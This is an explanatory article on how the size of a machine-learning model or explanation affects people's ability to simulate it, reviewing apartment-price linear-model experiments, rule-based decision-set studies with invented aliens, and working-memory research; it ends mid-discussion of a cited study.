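# How the size of a model or explanation affects people's ability to simulate it

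## Simulation tests and the meanings of size

A machine-learning model is a procedure, learned from past data, that turns inputs into an output, such as the facts of an apartment into a price or a list of symptoms into a drug. Many models are far too long for anyone to follow, but some are short enough to fit on a card, and a person could use the card to work out what the model will do. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to make models understandable to people, test this by showing a person how a model works, giving them an input, and asking what the model will output. The person's attempt is a *simulation*, and a model that people can simulate well has high *simulatability*. By varying how much the person must read or compute, researchers can find out whether smaller models are easier to follow, and by how much.

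### What the participant sees and does

*ConSim* (2025) sets out a framework that divides simulation tests into three phases. The participant first reads a description of the task and perhaps an explanation of the model as a whole. They then see example inputs with the model's outputs. Finally, they see new inputs and have to predict the model's outputs.

The apartment-price experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) follow this pattern closely. Participants read the instructions, worked through ten apartments with the model's predictions shown, and then moved on to twelve new ones. For each new apartment, the screen showed eight facts, such as floor area and number of bathrooms, next to a picture of the model. Participants marked their guess of the model's predicted price on a scale before seeing the actual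 prediction.

People who know the property market may guess well without consulting the model. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) invented aliens with unusual tastes in food so that participants couldn't rely on such knowledge. Participants saw three observations about an alien, a small dictionary of which foods count as grains, vegetables and so on, and a *decision set*. A decision set is an unordered list of if-then rules, one to a line, that each map conditions to an output. Participants ticked boxes to choose a meal that fitted the rules, and everything stayed on the screen until they submitted an answer.

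Verification and counterfactual tasks are closely related to simulation. In a verification task, the participant judges whether a proposed output agrees with the explanation. In a counterfactual task, the participant judges whether a change to one input changes the result. People can be good at one of these three tasks and poor at another, so a result about simulation does not necessarily apply to the other two.

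### Scoring an answer

Take an invented points score for loans. Every applicant starts with 10 points, gains 3 for each year in the current job and loses 4 for each missed payment. The model approves anyone with 20 points or more. An applicant has five years in the job and two missed payments:

10 + (3 × 5) − (4 × 2) = 17 points, so the model refuses.

Suppose Ana overlooks one of the missed payments. She gets 21 and answers "approve", which is wrong. Ben multiplies incorrectly and gets 19, but his answer, "refuse", still counts as right.

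*Simulation accuracy* is the share of inputs for which the person's answer matches the model's output. If Ana matches the model on six applicants out of eight, her accuracy is 75%. When the output is a number, researchers can instead use *simulation error*, the absolute difference between the model's prediction (*m*) and the person's guess of it (*u*ₘ), which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues write as |*m* − *u*ₘ|. If the test had asked for points, Ana's error would have been 4 and Ben's 2, so Ben's mistake would have affected his simulation error even though it didn't affect his accuracy. Both measures compare the person's answer with the model's output, regardless of whether the applicant later repays the loan, so a perfect simulation of a bad model reproduces its mistakes.

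An accuracy score means little unless we know how well someone could do by guessing. If the loan model refuses nine applicants in ten, a participant who always answers "refuse" scores 90% without understanding the model. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, avoided this problem by choosing inputs so that half the correct answers were "yes" and half were "no", which made chance accuracy 50%.

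*Response time* is how many seconds a person takes to answer. Lage and colleagues measured it from when the question appeared to when the participant pressed the submit button. Time and accuracy need to be interpreted together, because a careful person can often make up for a difficult explanation by going slowly. Participants in the alien experiments were told to put accuracy first and speed second, so a harder explanation may slow them down while barely changing the share of right answers.

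Simulation tests have no standard version. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) makes this point by comparing the absolute-error measure with its own, the rate of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. An error in dollars can't be converted into percentage points of accuracy, so comparisons of size are safest within a single experiment.

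### What "size" can mean

Talk of a small model runs together several different counts.

The size of a model that works by arithmetic is usually measured by its number of *features*, the input variables that it uses. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds up the results. A model may use only some of the facts that people are shown. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared a two-feature model with an eight-feature model, but every participant saw all eight facts about each apartment.

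A set of rules can grow by gaining lines or by gaining terms within a line. Lage and colleagues varied these separately, and also varied the number of *cognitive chunks*, which are intermediate concepts built from several conditions. The rules can define a chunk once and then refer to it by name, or they can spell out its conditions wherever they apply. Naming a chunk reduces one kind of size, the length of the rules that use it, but increases another, the number of definitions to look up.

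Other explanations consist of pictures or lists. An explanation of an image classifier may show the concepts, such as stripes or grass, that counted towards the output. An explanation made of graphs may have one curve for each feature. The effort of reading it plausibly depends on the bends in the curves as well as the number of curves, which is why the graph experiments use "visual chunks".

Decision trees bring out a further distinction. A decision tree is a flow chart of questions, in which each answer leads either to another question or to an output. Its *depth* is the largest number of questions that any input has to pass through. Here are two invented trees for the loan decision:

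```
TREE A
Missed a payment?
  yes -> Income above 40,000?   yes -> approve
                                no  -> refuse
  no  -> In debt?               yes -> refuse
                                no  -> approve

TREE B
Missed a payment?
  yes -> refuse
  no  -> In debt?
           no  -> approve
           yes -> Income above 40,000?   yes -> approve


no  -> refuse
```

Each tree has three questions and four endings, so they are the same size on the page. Tree A requires two questions for every applicant. Tree B requires one question for an applicant with a missed payment and three for an applicant in debt with no missed payment. Tree B is deeper, but it takes less work on average if most applicants have missed a payment.

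As a tree grows, its total size can increase much faster than the work needed for one input. A full tree of depth *d*, in which every path has the same length, contains 2^*d* − 1 questions. At depth 3 it has 7 questions and any one input needs 3 of them, while at depth 10 it has 1,023 and any one input needs 10. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) concluded that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the model's total size and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction. Slack and colleagues measured the second with an operation count, the number of arithmetic and logical steps a model performs on one input. In a linear model, the two sizes grow together because every input needs every coefficient.

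### Hidden models and simplified explanations

Size is also distinct from visibility. With a *clear model*, a person can see the internal workings, such as the coefficients, while with a *black-box model* they see only inputs and outputs. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested both two-feature and eight-feature models in clear and black-box versions, which let them separate the effect of size from that of visibility. Visibility also changes the task, because a person can calculate a clear model's answer but has to extrapolate a black box's answer from the examples in the learning phase.

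So far the person has been simulating a model by looking at that very model, or by watching what it does. Much work in interpretability deals with another case, in which the model is too complex to show and the person gets a simplified explanation of it. Decision sets can play either part. As Lage and colleagues point out, a decision set can be the trained model, or it can approximate a neural network in the neighbourhood of one input. (A neural network passes its inputs through layers of many small weighted sums.)

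In the second case, a person can mispredict the model either by misapplying the explanation or by applying it correctly where it disagrees with the model. An explanation's *fidelity* is how often it agrees with the model. If fidelity is 90%, a reader who applies the explanation without error will match the model on 90 inputs in 100. Shortening an explanation may make it easier to follow but lower its fidelity. The alien experiments avoid this problem because Lage and colleagues wrote the rules by hand, and the rules did not explain another model.

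Explanations of complex models have had mixed results in simulation tests. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested five explanation methods on text and tabular data. Simulatability clearly improved in only two cases. LIME, which fits a simple approximation around one input, helped on tabular data, and a method based on prototypes, or typical cases, helped in counterfactual tests. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped, which is a reason to measure simulatability rather than rely on opinions about what looks simple.

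### Why researchers expected smaller to be easier

Lipton gave the best-known statement of the expectation that smaller models are easier to simulate. He suggested that to understand a model fully, a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and "in reasonable time step through every calculation" behind the prediction. This requirement fits the common view that *sparse* linear models, which use few of the available features, are more interpretable than dense ones. A person who has to perform every step should take less time and make fewer mistakes when there are fewer steps.

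Sparsity is also practical because a training program can count features or rules and penalise each additional one. Nobody can run an experiment on human participants for every candidate model, so the count is used in place of the human result. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) ties simulatability to the cognitive load of tracing a decision path, and still implements it by limiting the structure of models. Some papers set a specific limit. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) allows "a person of normal cognition" a linear regression with two variables at most, or a tree of depth 2 with four endings. Tree A would just pass and Tree B would fail, even though both contain the same three questions.

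Lipton conceded that what counts as a reasonable time to simulate a model is subjective. He argued that human cognition is limited enough that the ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude, though that is still a wide range. He also denied that any family of models is interpretable by nature, because an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

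When models differ greatly in size, size is hard to dispute as a stand-in for how easy they are to follow. Nobody expects a tree of 5,000 nodes to be as easy to follow as a tree of five, an example from Lage and colleagues. But designers mostly choose between closer sizes, such as four rules and eight, and they can't tell by intuition how much harder the larger model will be to follow. They may even be wrong that it will be harder. Lage and colleagues cite earlier studies in which larger models were sometimes more interpretable, and they raise the possibility that longer explanations make people think more slowly and carefully.

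### Working memory and a page that stays in view

There is also a psychological argument for preferring small models. *Cognitive load* is the mental effort and working memory that a task demands, and working memory is the limited store of information people can keep in mind while they use it. The argument is that explanations should be small because working memory is limited.

The usual authority on the limits of immediate memory is Miller (1956), *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. In one experiment he reviewed, people who heard a list at one item per second could repeat about nine binary digits or about five short words. A word carries far more information than a binary digit, so Miller concluded that immediate memory is limited by the number of items, which he called chunks, and hardly at all by the information in each. Practice can enlarge chunks. The psychologist Sidney Smith,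 who could recall 12 octal digits, drilled himself in renaming pairs of binary digits as single digits, and 12 chunks then held 24 binary digits. What counts as a chunk therefore depends on the person. An estate agent may take in "two bedrooms, one bathroom" as one item where a newcomer takes in two.

Later research lowered the estimate. Cowan's *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) treats Miller's seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and argues for a limit of three to five chunks, averaging about four, when people cannot rehearse or group the items. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes a later experiment in which people recalled about three chunks, whatever the length of the list, when they could not rehearse silently. Researchers still disagree about what kind of limit this is. According to *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory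 capacity*, some think memory has a fixed number of slots, while others think any number of items can share one resource, with each item remembered less precisely as more are added.

Memory limits of seven or four items don't imply that an explanation should have no more than that many parts. Miller's listeners had to answer from memory because the list was gone. A participant with the loan score on the screen needs to remember only the running total and their place, whether the list has three lines or thirty. Slack and colleagues further reduced what participants had to remember by giving them boxes for writing down intermediate results of the arithmetic.

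Miller made the same objection himself. In 1998 an editor, Mark Halpern, wrote to him about a director who had capped lists in technical manuals at seven items, or nine at most. Miller replied that seven was a limit on immediate recall and on judgments along a single dimension, such as loudness, and that neither has anything to do with "a person's capacity to comprehend printed text". Tufte (2003) reproduces the reply in *The magical number seven, plus or minus two*, a web page that has the same title as Miller's paper.

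People rely little on memory when they can look again. In *Regulating Memory Use*, Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to copy a pattern of six bars that they could look back at as often as they liked. Participants placed about 1.4 bars per look, rising to about 1.6 when the pattern was further away. Those with a larger measured memory capacity did not place more bars per look.

Length still has drawbacks. Hoogerbrugge, Strauch and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent resampling of external information despite 25 repetitions*, had 15 people search a display for one, two or four target shapes, which they could re-inspect at will. With four targets, people still looked back almost twice per search on the 25th repetition of the same set. Searches with more targets took longer and produced more errors. Bars and shapes are very different from rules and coefficients, but the same pattern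 seems likely for an explanation that stays in view. Extra material would take more time and lead to more errors, but performance need not drop suddenly at the fifth or eighth item.

Hoogerbrugge, Strauch and colleagues (2024) note in *Just-in-Time Encoding Into Visual Working Memory Is Contingent Upon Constant Availability* that people in earlier studies relied more on memory when they had to wait before looking again. An explanation that runs over several screens or sits behind a button may therefore bring back some of the memory limit that a single page removes by keeping everything in view.

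## Two features or eight: simulating a linear model of apartment prices

If extra material takes effort even when it stays in view, a price formula with eight terms should be harder to simulate than one with two. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this on 1,250 people and repeated the experiment on another 750. People who could see the two-feature formula simulated it far better than any other group, while those who could see the eight-feature formula did worst, behind even those who saw no formula.

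### The same predictions in four presentations

The apartments were sold on the Upper West Side of New York between 2013 and 2015. The researchers fitted a linear model to the two most predictive features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and rounded the coefficients to make them readable. For the larger model, they kept those two coefficients and the constant term and fitted coefficients for six more features: the number of bedrooms, the total number of rooms, the maintenance fee, how long the apartment had been for sale, and its distances from the subway and from a school. The models explain 82% of the variance in selling prices.

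Because the larger model contains the smaller one, the two give similar predictions. The researchers picked ten training apartments and ten typical test apartments for which the two predictions matched when rounded to the nearest $100,000, and showed participants only the rounded figures. So everyone saw the same apartments at the same predicted prices, and only the presentation of the model differed. The simulation results exclude two more test apartments, which had odd layouts and were used to test error detection.

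The researchers recruited the participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and assigned them at random to five groups of about 250. The four main groups combined the two sizes with the two kinds of visibility:

- *clear-2*: two features, coefficients visible
- *clear-8*: eight features, coefficients visible
- *black-box-2*: two features, workings hidden
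- *black-box-8*: eight features, workings hidden

The fifth group had no model to simulate, so its members only estimated prices. Their estimates gave the researchers a baseline for judging whether a model helps people estimate prices.

Every participant first had to answer a multiple-choice question about how many features the model used. In the training phase, participants saw the model's prediction for each apartment, estimated the apartment's selling price, and then learned the true price. In the test phase, they saw the model's prediction after each guess, so the black-box groups began the test with ten examples to learn from and gained one more with each apartment.

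Every group saw all eight facts, so clear-2 participants had to ignore six of them. The experiment therefore changed both how many numbers people had to use and, in the opposite direction, how many they had to ignore.

### Working out a price by hand

The instructions for the clear-2 group explained the whole model in a few lines. Each bathroom is worth $350,000, each square foot is worth $1,000, and the model then subtracts an "adjustment factor" of $260,000. One of the test apartments had one bathroom and 925 square feet:

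(1 × $350,000) + (925 × $1,000) − $260,000 = $1,015,000

Participants saw this prediction as $1.0 million. The sum is fairly easy for seven of the ten typical test apartments. They have one bathroom, so the model predicts $1,000 per square foot plus $90,000.

Simulating the eight-feature model takes much more calculation for the same apartment. The six other coefficients, listed below, come from solving equations based on the published tables of apartments and predictions, and they reproduce the apartment's published prediction to the dollar.

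| Feature | Value | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms | 1 | $350,000 | $350,000 |
| Floor area (square feet) | 925 | $1,000 | $925,000 |
| Bedrooms | 1 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Total rooms | 3 | −$25,000 | −$75,000 |
| Days on the market | 80 | −$200 | −$16,000 |
| Maintenance fee (dollars) | 954 | −$110 | −$104,940 |
| Distance from subway (miles) | 0.173 | $100,000 | $17,300 |
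| Distance from school (miles) | 0.312 | $100,000 | $31,200 |
| Adjustment factor | | | −$260,000 |
| **Prediction** | | | **$957,560** |

Going from two features to eight raises the number of operations from 4 (two multiplications, an addition and a subtraction) to 16. The steps also get harder. Multiplying 925 by 1,000 only requires adding three zeros, but few people can multiply 954 by 110 in their heads while remembering a running total.

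The extra work changes the answer by $57,440, but the rounded answer stays the same. The researchers chose all ten typical test apartments so that this would be true. A clear-8 participant could have ignored the six added features for these apartments and still reached the same rounded answer.

Participants could not have known this, and the coefficients are misleading about which features matter. At $100,000 per mile, distance from the subway looks a hundred times as important as floor area at $1,000 per square foot. But distance contributes $17,300 to this apartment's price, while floor area contributes $925,000. People have to multiply out the terms, at least roughly, before they can tell which ones are safe to drop.

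### How far off the guesses were

The second experiment repeated the first with prices and maintenance fees divided by ten, to match typical prices in the United States. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues wanted to rule out the possibility that New York's prices had simply bewildered people from elsewhere. These are the mean simulation errors on the ten typical apartments:

| Group | Experiment 1 (New York prices) | Experiment 2 (scaled-down prices) |
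|---|---|---|
| Clear-2 | $132,000 | $12,000 |
| Clear-8 | $261,000 | $26,000 |
| Black-box-2 | $206,000 | $20,000 |
| Black-box-8 | $239,000 | $22,000 |

The average selling price in the first experiment was $1.2 million, so the clear-2 group missed the model's prediction by about 11% of that average and the clear-8 group by about 22%. The proportions were nearly the same in the second experiment and the groups came in the same order, which shows that the result doesn't depend on the level of prices. The second experiment is less informative about anything else, because the same team used the same apartments and recruitment site and, in effect, the same formula.

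Two crude strategies provide baselines for judging the errors. Someone who answered "$1.2 million" for all ten apartments in the first experiment would have been wrong by $390,000 on average. All four groups did much better than that, so even the black-box groups had learned something about the model. Someone who multiplied the floor area by $1,000 and ignored every other feature would have been wrong by about $190,000. The clear-8 group had that coefficient on the screen and would have done better on average by using it alone.

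The average error of $132,000 for clear-2 also calls for caution, because a person who did the short sum correctly and rounded the result would have an error of zero. Either many participants were estimating, or a smaller number made large errors. The clear-2 model was therefore easy to simulate only in comparison with the alternatives.

### Which comparisons the researchers planned

Before collecting the data, the researchers registered the prediction that people would simulate a clear model with few features best. They tested it by comparing the clear-2 group with the other three main groups combined. The clear-2 group had lower error in both experiments (*t*(994) = −12.06 and *t*(594) = −10.41, both *p* < 0.001). A *t* of −12 means that the gap is twelve times its standard error, the typical variation due to chance, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

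The cause of this result is somewhat unclear because the three comparison groups differ from clear-2 in different ways. Black-box-2 has the same number of features but its workings are hidden, clear-8 has visible workings but more features, and black-box-8 has more features and hidden workings. Clear-2 could beat their average because it is small, because its workings are visible, or because it combines the two.

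The finding that the clear-8 group did worst was post hoc. The researchers had seen in the data that this group made slightly larger errors in estimating the true prices, and then checked where else it stood out. Its simulation error was higher than that of the other three main groups together in both experiments (*t*(994) = 7.96 and *t*(594) = 7.23, both *p* < 0.001). Post hoc findings are usually weaker evidence, because a researcher who makes enough comparisons will find some differences by chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation here, because the *t* values are large and the same pattern appeared in two separate samples.

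### Visible workings help a short formula

An analysis that treats size and visibility as separate factors is more revealing than either of these comparisons. In the first experiment, making the coefficients visible had opposite effects at the two sizes:

- With two features, the error fell from $206,000 to $132,000, a gain of $74,000.
- With eight features, the error rose from $239,000 to $261,000, a loss of $22,000.

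The effect of showing the model's coefficients depended on the number of features, which statisticians call an interaction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report a large interaction in both experiments (*F*(1, 994) = 41.48 and *F*(1, 594) = 43.14, both *p* < 0.001). In the second experiment, visible coefficients reduced the error by $8,000 with two features and increased it by $4,000 with eight.

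The evidence that visibility helped with two features is much stronger than the evidence that it hurt with eight. The interaction test shows that visibility helped less with eight features than with two, which would also be true if it had made no difference with eight. The post hoc test doesn't establish a loss either, because it compares clear-8 with a mixture that includes the very accurate clear-2 group. Testing for a loss requires comparing clear-8 with black-box-8. A rough calculation from the published means and *F* values puts that gap at about two standard errors in the first experiment and three in the second, whereas the two-feature gain in the first experiment is about seven. So the loss is probably real but modest. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues have made their data and code public, so anyone can run the direct comparison.

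Going from two features to eight added $129,000 to the average error when people could see the coefficients, but only $33,000 when they couldn't. In the second experiment, the figures were $14,000 and $2,000. This makes sense if size matters mainly because more features require more arithmetic. People who couldn't see the coefficients extrapolated from the examples, so they had no sum to do at either size. Knowing that only two features counted may have helped them a little, since they had fewer columns to search for a pattern.

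Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that people shown eight coefficients did worse than people shown none because the display held too much information. Some participants may also have left the calculation unfinished. Someone who adds only the contributions of bathrooms, floor area and bedrooms for the apartment in the table gets $1,365,000, which is about $400,000 more than the model predicts and further off than a sensible guess from the examples would be. The experiments didn't record how people arrived at their answers, so they can't show whether participants abandoned the sum, got it wrong or never began it.

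### Remembering the coefficients

A short formula may have another advantage, which the researchers found by accident. While preparing a later experiment, they ran a small pilot in which people estimated an apartment's price, saw the model and its prediction, and then revised their estimate before going on to the next apartment. Because people made each first estimate before seeing the prediction for that apartment, the first estimates should have been much the same in every group.

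Participants in the clear-2 group made first estimates that were closer to the model's predictions, which they had not yet seen, than other participants' estimates were (*t*(239) = −3.42, *p* < 0.001). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the clear-2 group had learned the two coefficients, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and were applying them to new apartments. The researchers needed first estimates that the model had not influenced, so they changed the design to have participants make all their first estimates before seeing the model.

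The pilot's evidence is suggestive but indirect, because the researchers asked people what the apartments were worth and did not ask them to simulate the model or recall its coefficients. Participants might have remembered both coefficients, or might have learned only that a bathroom adds a lot to the price of an apartment in this neighbourhood.

More recent work supports the idea that people can remember and use a few coefficients. In *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 people predicted how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms. Some participants learned from a simplified explanation, a linear model with either three or six coefficients. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between trials that showed the explanation on the screen and trials that hid it. For participants who learned from a decision tree, hiding it reduced accuracy by 11 percentage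 points on wines and 15 on mushrooms.

In an earlier, think-aloud part of the project, one student said that hiding the coefficients made no difference because "I can remember the whole thing anyway". Another had forgotten all but the first. But people may also do as well without the coefficients because they make little use of the exact values when they have them. Several students said they skipped the multiplication, noted whether each coefficient was positive or negative, and judged from bars on the screen whether the feature's value was high or low. This method requires remembering only the signs, which is much easier than remembering a formula.

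### How far the result reaches

Comparing models with two and eight features can show that size affects people's ability to simulate a model, but not how their error changes between those sizes. Error might rise steadily with each added feature, or it might stay low up to four or five and then jump when people stop trying to do the sum. The comparison doesn't help a designer choose between three features and five.

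The particular features also matter. The smaller model's coefficients are unusually easy to calculate with, and nobody knows how much of its advantage would remain if floor area were worth $1,130 per square foot. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that bathrooms and floor area may seem an odd pair, and that people might have found bedrooms and bathrooms more natural.

They also worry about the larger model's negative coefficient for total rooms. It is negative because total rooms overlaps with bedrooms and bathrooms, which the model already counts, but to a layperson it appears to mean that an extra room makes an apartment cheaper. The two distance coefficients are just as strange, since they raise the predicted price the further an apartment is from the subway or a school.

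The odd coefficients would trouble a participant who relied on common sense for part of the sum, but not one who mechanically followed the formula. For the apartment in the table, a participant who assumed that rooms add value, and so added $75,000 instead of subtracting it, would be wrong by $150,000 on that term alone. Some of the clear-8 group's difficulty may therefore come from the odd coefficients, in which case a model with eight intuitive features would be easier to simulate than this one.

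The participants were laypeople doing a short task for a flat fee, so they had little reason to work carefully through sixteen steps. Property valuers or data scientists might do better with the long formula. The researchers say that different kinds of user, model or subject matter, among other factors, could change their findings.

### Studies with other numbers of features

The most similar tests outside this study used different tasks and found weaker effects. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan and colleagues assigned each participant to a simple or a complex explanation, which for the linear models meant three coefficients or six. Complexity had no significant effect on accuracy, and they dropped it from the rest of their analysis.

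Six features may still be harder to simulate than three. The 340 participants were split among three forms of explanation, two sizes and two datasets, which left about 28 people in each combination, compared with about 250 in each group of the first apartment experiment. A study with groups that small could easily have missed a moderate effect. The answers were also cruder. Participants chose between two classes, so they only had to work out whether the total was above or below zero. They could get the sign right even if their total was far off, whereas an error of $100,000 counts in the apartment task.

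When only the sign of the total mattered, students in the think-aloud interviews concentrated on the features with large effects and estimated the rest. One dismissed two small contributions as "just fractions of the values". Students had trouble when the total was close to zero, where the small terms could determine its sign.

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, found similar behaviour among 20 students who worked with only five features. Without an explanation, the students settled on a few features that seemed to matter and ignored the others. When bars showed each feature's contribution, they mostly read the longest bars and consulted the short ones only in close cases. People may therefore use fewer features than they see on the screen. The bars also spare the reader the multiplication that a list of coefficients requires. If the clear-8 group struggled because the important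 terms were hard to find, showing contributions might remove much of the difficulty, but this hasn't been tested.

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) tested a much wider range of sizes. They showed 796 Mechanical Turk workers explanations of models that predict Airbnb prices, varying the number of features from 1 to 19 in steps of two. They found no evidence that the number of features mattered, and contrasted this with the apartment experiments.

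The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because their participants saw explanations of two models side by side and picked the model that would be more accurate in practice, rather than simulating either one. Participants with real explanations chose correctly only 51% to 62% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 55% for those with randomly generated explanations. When an explanation barely helps people with a task, its length can make little difference. Dinu and colleagues accept the apartment results but dispute the assumption that a model that is easy to simulate will also be easy to judge.

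## Lines, terms and named concepts in rule-based explanations

Every term of the apartment formula affects every price, so a reader who skips one risks getting the answer wrong. But for any given input, most rules in a decision set don't apply, and a reader who finds the one that does can ignore the rest. Lage and colleagues found that an extra rule slowed people down by about one second and an extra concept by about six, but neither had a significant effect on how often people answered correctly.

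### Working through a decision set

Here is an invented decision set of the kind they used, with the cognitive chunk "restless" first named and then spelled out.

```
NAMED
sneezing or humming     -> restless
restless and weekend    -> fruit and grains
restless and working    -> dairy or vegetables
calm and weekend        -> spices

SPELLED OUT
(sneezing or humming) and weekend   -> fruit and grains
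(sneezing or humming) and working   -> dairy or vegetables
calm and weekend                    -> spices
```

Suppose that an alien is sneezing and it is the weekend. A reader of the named version finds "sneezing" in the first line, learns that the alien is restless, and then searches again for "restless". Two rules mention it, and the first also requires the weekend, so the alien wants fruit and grains. The reader looks up those categories in the dictionary and ticks, say, apples and rice. In the spelled-out version, "sneezing" appears in the two candidate rules themselves, so the reader finds them with one search.

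The named version uses more terms, though it looks tidier. A concept with *k* conditions that the rules use *n* times takes *k* × *n* terms when spelled out. Naming it takes *k* + *n* + 1 terms, with *k* for the conditions, *n* for the uses and one for the name in the definition. Here *k* and *n* are both 2, so naming takes five terms instead of four. With three conditions and three uses, it would take seven instead of nine.

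### What the researchers varied

Lage and colleagues ran each of their three experiments in two settings. The aliens wanted meals in one setting and needed medicine for their symptoms in the other, which the researchers expected to feel more serious. The questions had the same logic in both. The researchers gave each drug a name starting with the first letter of its class, so that drugs would be as easy to recognise as foods. For example, Aerove, Adenon and Athoxin were all antibiotics.

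The experiments varied these kinds of size:

- *Length:* 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each output.
- *Cognitive chunks:* 1, 3 or 5, either named or spelled out, in a set with four lines besides any definitions.
- *Repetition:* 2, 3, 4 or 5 appearances of the conditions that described the alien, in a set of six lines.

The researchers lengthened the outputs rather than the conditions because people could skim the conditions for a matching word but had to read an output in full. Every combination appeared once each as a simulation, verification and counterfactual question. They recruited 150 people on Mechanical Turk for each experiment in each setting, 900 in all, and analysed the answers of 367.

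Most of the same team had already run a simpler version of the study, published as *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018). They recruited 600 people, analysed data from 452 of them, and asked only verification questions, in which people check a suggested answer. The explanations had 2, 6 or 10 lines, and the numbers of chunks and repetitions each varied from 1 to 5. The results are relevant to simulation because Lage and colleagues think people probably simulate the explanation before checking the answer.

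### Seconds per line and per concept

Both teams used regression to estimate how many seconds longer participants took with each addition. They included only correct answers and compared each response time with the participant's own average. Bold figures in the table remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

| Change to the explanation | Medicine, 2019 | Recipes, 2019 | Medicine, 2018 | Recipes, 2018 |
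|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | **+1.2** | +1.0 | **+3.3** | **+3.8** |
| One more term in each output | **+2.4** | +1.6 | +1.7 | +1.3 |
| One more chunk | **+6.0** | **+5.9** | **+4.6** | **+8.4** |
| Chunks spelled out, not named | **−13.0** | **−7.9** | **−11.8** | **−15.3** |
| One more repetition | +1.9 | +0.9 | +2.1 | **+2.4** |

The 2019 estimates pool the three tasks, so none is specific to simulation. Lage and colleagues report that trends were similar across the tasks and that participants generally completed simulation fastest.

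By these estimates, extending a short explanation in the 2019 medicine setting by five lines would add about 6 seconds to each answer, as would adding one concept. Lengthening every output from two terms to five would add 7 seconds. Going from one concept to five would add 24 seconds, but spelling the concepts out would save about half of that.

The comparison between lines and chunks was uneven, however. Lage and colleagues wrote the chunk questions so that answering them required using every chunk. In the length experiments, each fact about the alien appeared three times whether the set had two lines or ten, so the longer sets had more text but no more mentions of anything relevant. The one second added by each extra line matches the time that Bin Rawshan and colleagues allow, in their computer model of a reader, for finding and taking in a single item. People in the 2019 experiments probably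 glanced at most of the extra lines and moved on. If so, the six seconds per chunk were mainly spent on another step of reasoning, and the one second per line was spent searching more text. This fits Lipton's distinction between a model's total size and the computation needed for one prediction.

The lack of a significant effect doesn't show that repetition is harmless. In the medicine setting, one more repetition added an estimated 1.9 seconds, more than the estimate for one more line. The repetition estimate was also much less precise, and the data are compatible with anything from a small decrease in time to an increase of about 5 seconds. Lage and colleagues conclude that designers might do better to limit length and new concepts than to reduce the overlap between rules. That advice is reasonable for concepts, but the evidence doesn't show that repetition matters less than length.

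The published account of the length effects also contains an error. Lage and colleagues write in their text that lines and output terms significantly affected response time only for recipes, but in their table, only the medicine effects are significant. The recipe *p*-values, 0.003 for lines and 0.04 for terms, are below the usual threshold of 0.05 but above the corrected threshold of about 0.0008, which is 0.05 divided by the 66 tests in the paper.

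The table is right, since its recipe column matches the figures in an earlier workshop paper (2018), where Lage and colleagues published the recipe data alone. They must have swapped the two settings when they wrote the text, where three other statements contain the same swap. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), the conference version, repeats it. The swap matters little, because the estimated effect of a line was almost the same in both settings and only the precision of the estimates differed.

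### Why naming a concept slowed people down

People were 8 to 13 seconds faster in the 2019 experiments, and 12 to 15 seconds faster in 2018, when the rules spelled concepts out instead of using names for them. The researchers had predicted that names would save time. People also tended to rate the spelled-out versions as easier, although people paid a flat fee of $3 may have liked questions they could finish quickly.

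Part of the delay comes from the extra lines needed to define each named concept. The explanations contained three concepts on average, so naming them added three lines. At the 2018 rate of 3.3 to 3.8 seconds per line, those lines would account for 10 or 11 seconds, most of the delay. Narayanan and colleagues considered this possibility but thought the delay looked too large for it. The 2019 results support their view, since three lines at about a second each explain less than half of the delay.

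The second search in the worked example could explain much of the rest. With a named concept, the reader has to go from the alien's symptoms to a definition, and then to the rules that use the name. Lage and colleagues suggest that people may prefer to find the answer in one long line, or that definitions make the whole set harder to scan. Highlighting the alien's symptoms wherever they appear might help with scanning, but the researchers didn't test this.

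The names themselves were also of little use. In one of Narayanan and colleagues' examples, an alien that was coughing or checking the news counted as "windy". Participants didn't already know this concept, and they had no chance to get used to it because each question introduced a different alien. Miller's chunks, by contrast, saved effort because people had learned them beforehand. In the 2019 experiments, the rules used each named chunk only twice, so readers gained almost nothing from learning its name. A concept that a doctor already uses, such as "fever", might be more useful.

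Lage and colleagues cite *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?* as evidence that recognisable intermediate concepts can sometimes speed up simulation. Schmid, Zeller and colleagues gave 78 students rules that defined four family relations: grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. The students saw a family tree and the rules for an unnamed relation *p*, and answered seven questions about it, such as whether *p* holds between Bill and Bob. Some versions of the rules included an intermediate concept that meant "parent", and some used meaningless labels instead of the words "mother" and "father".

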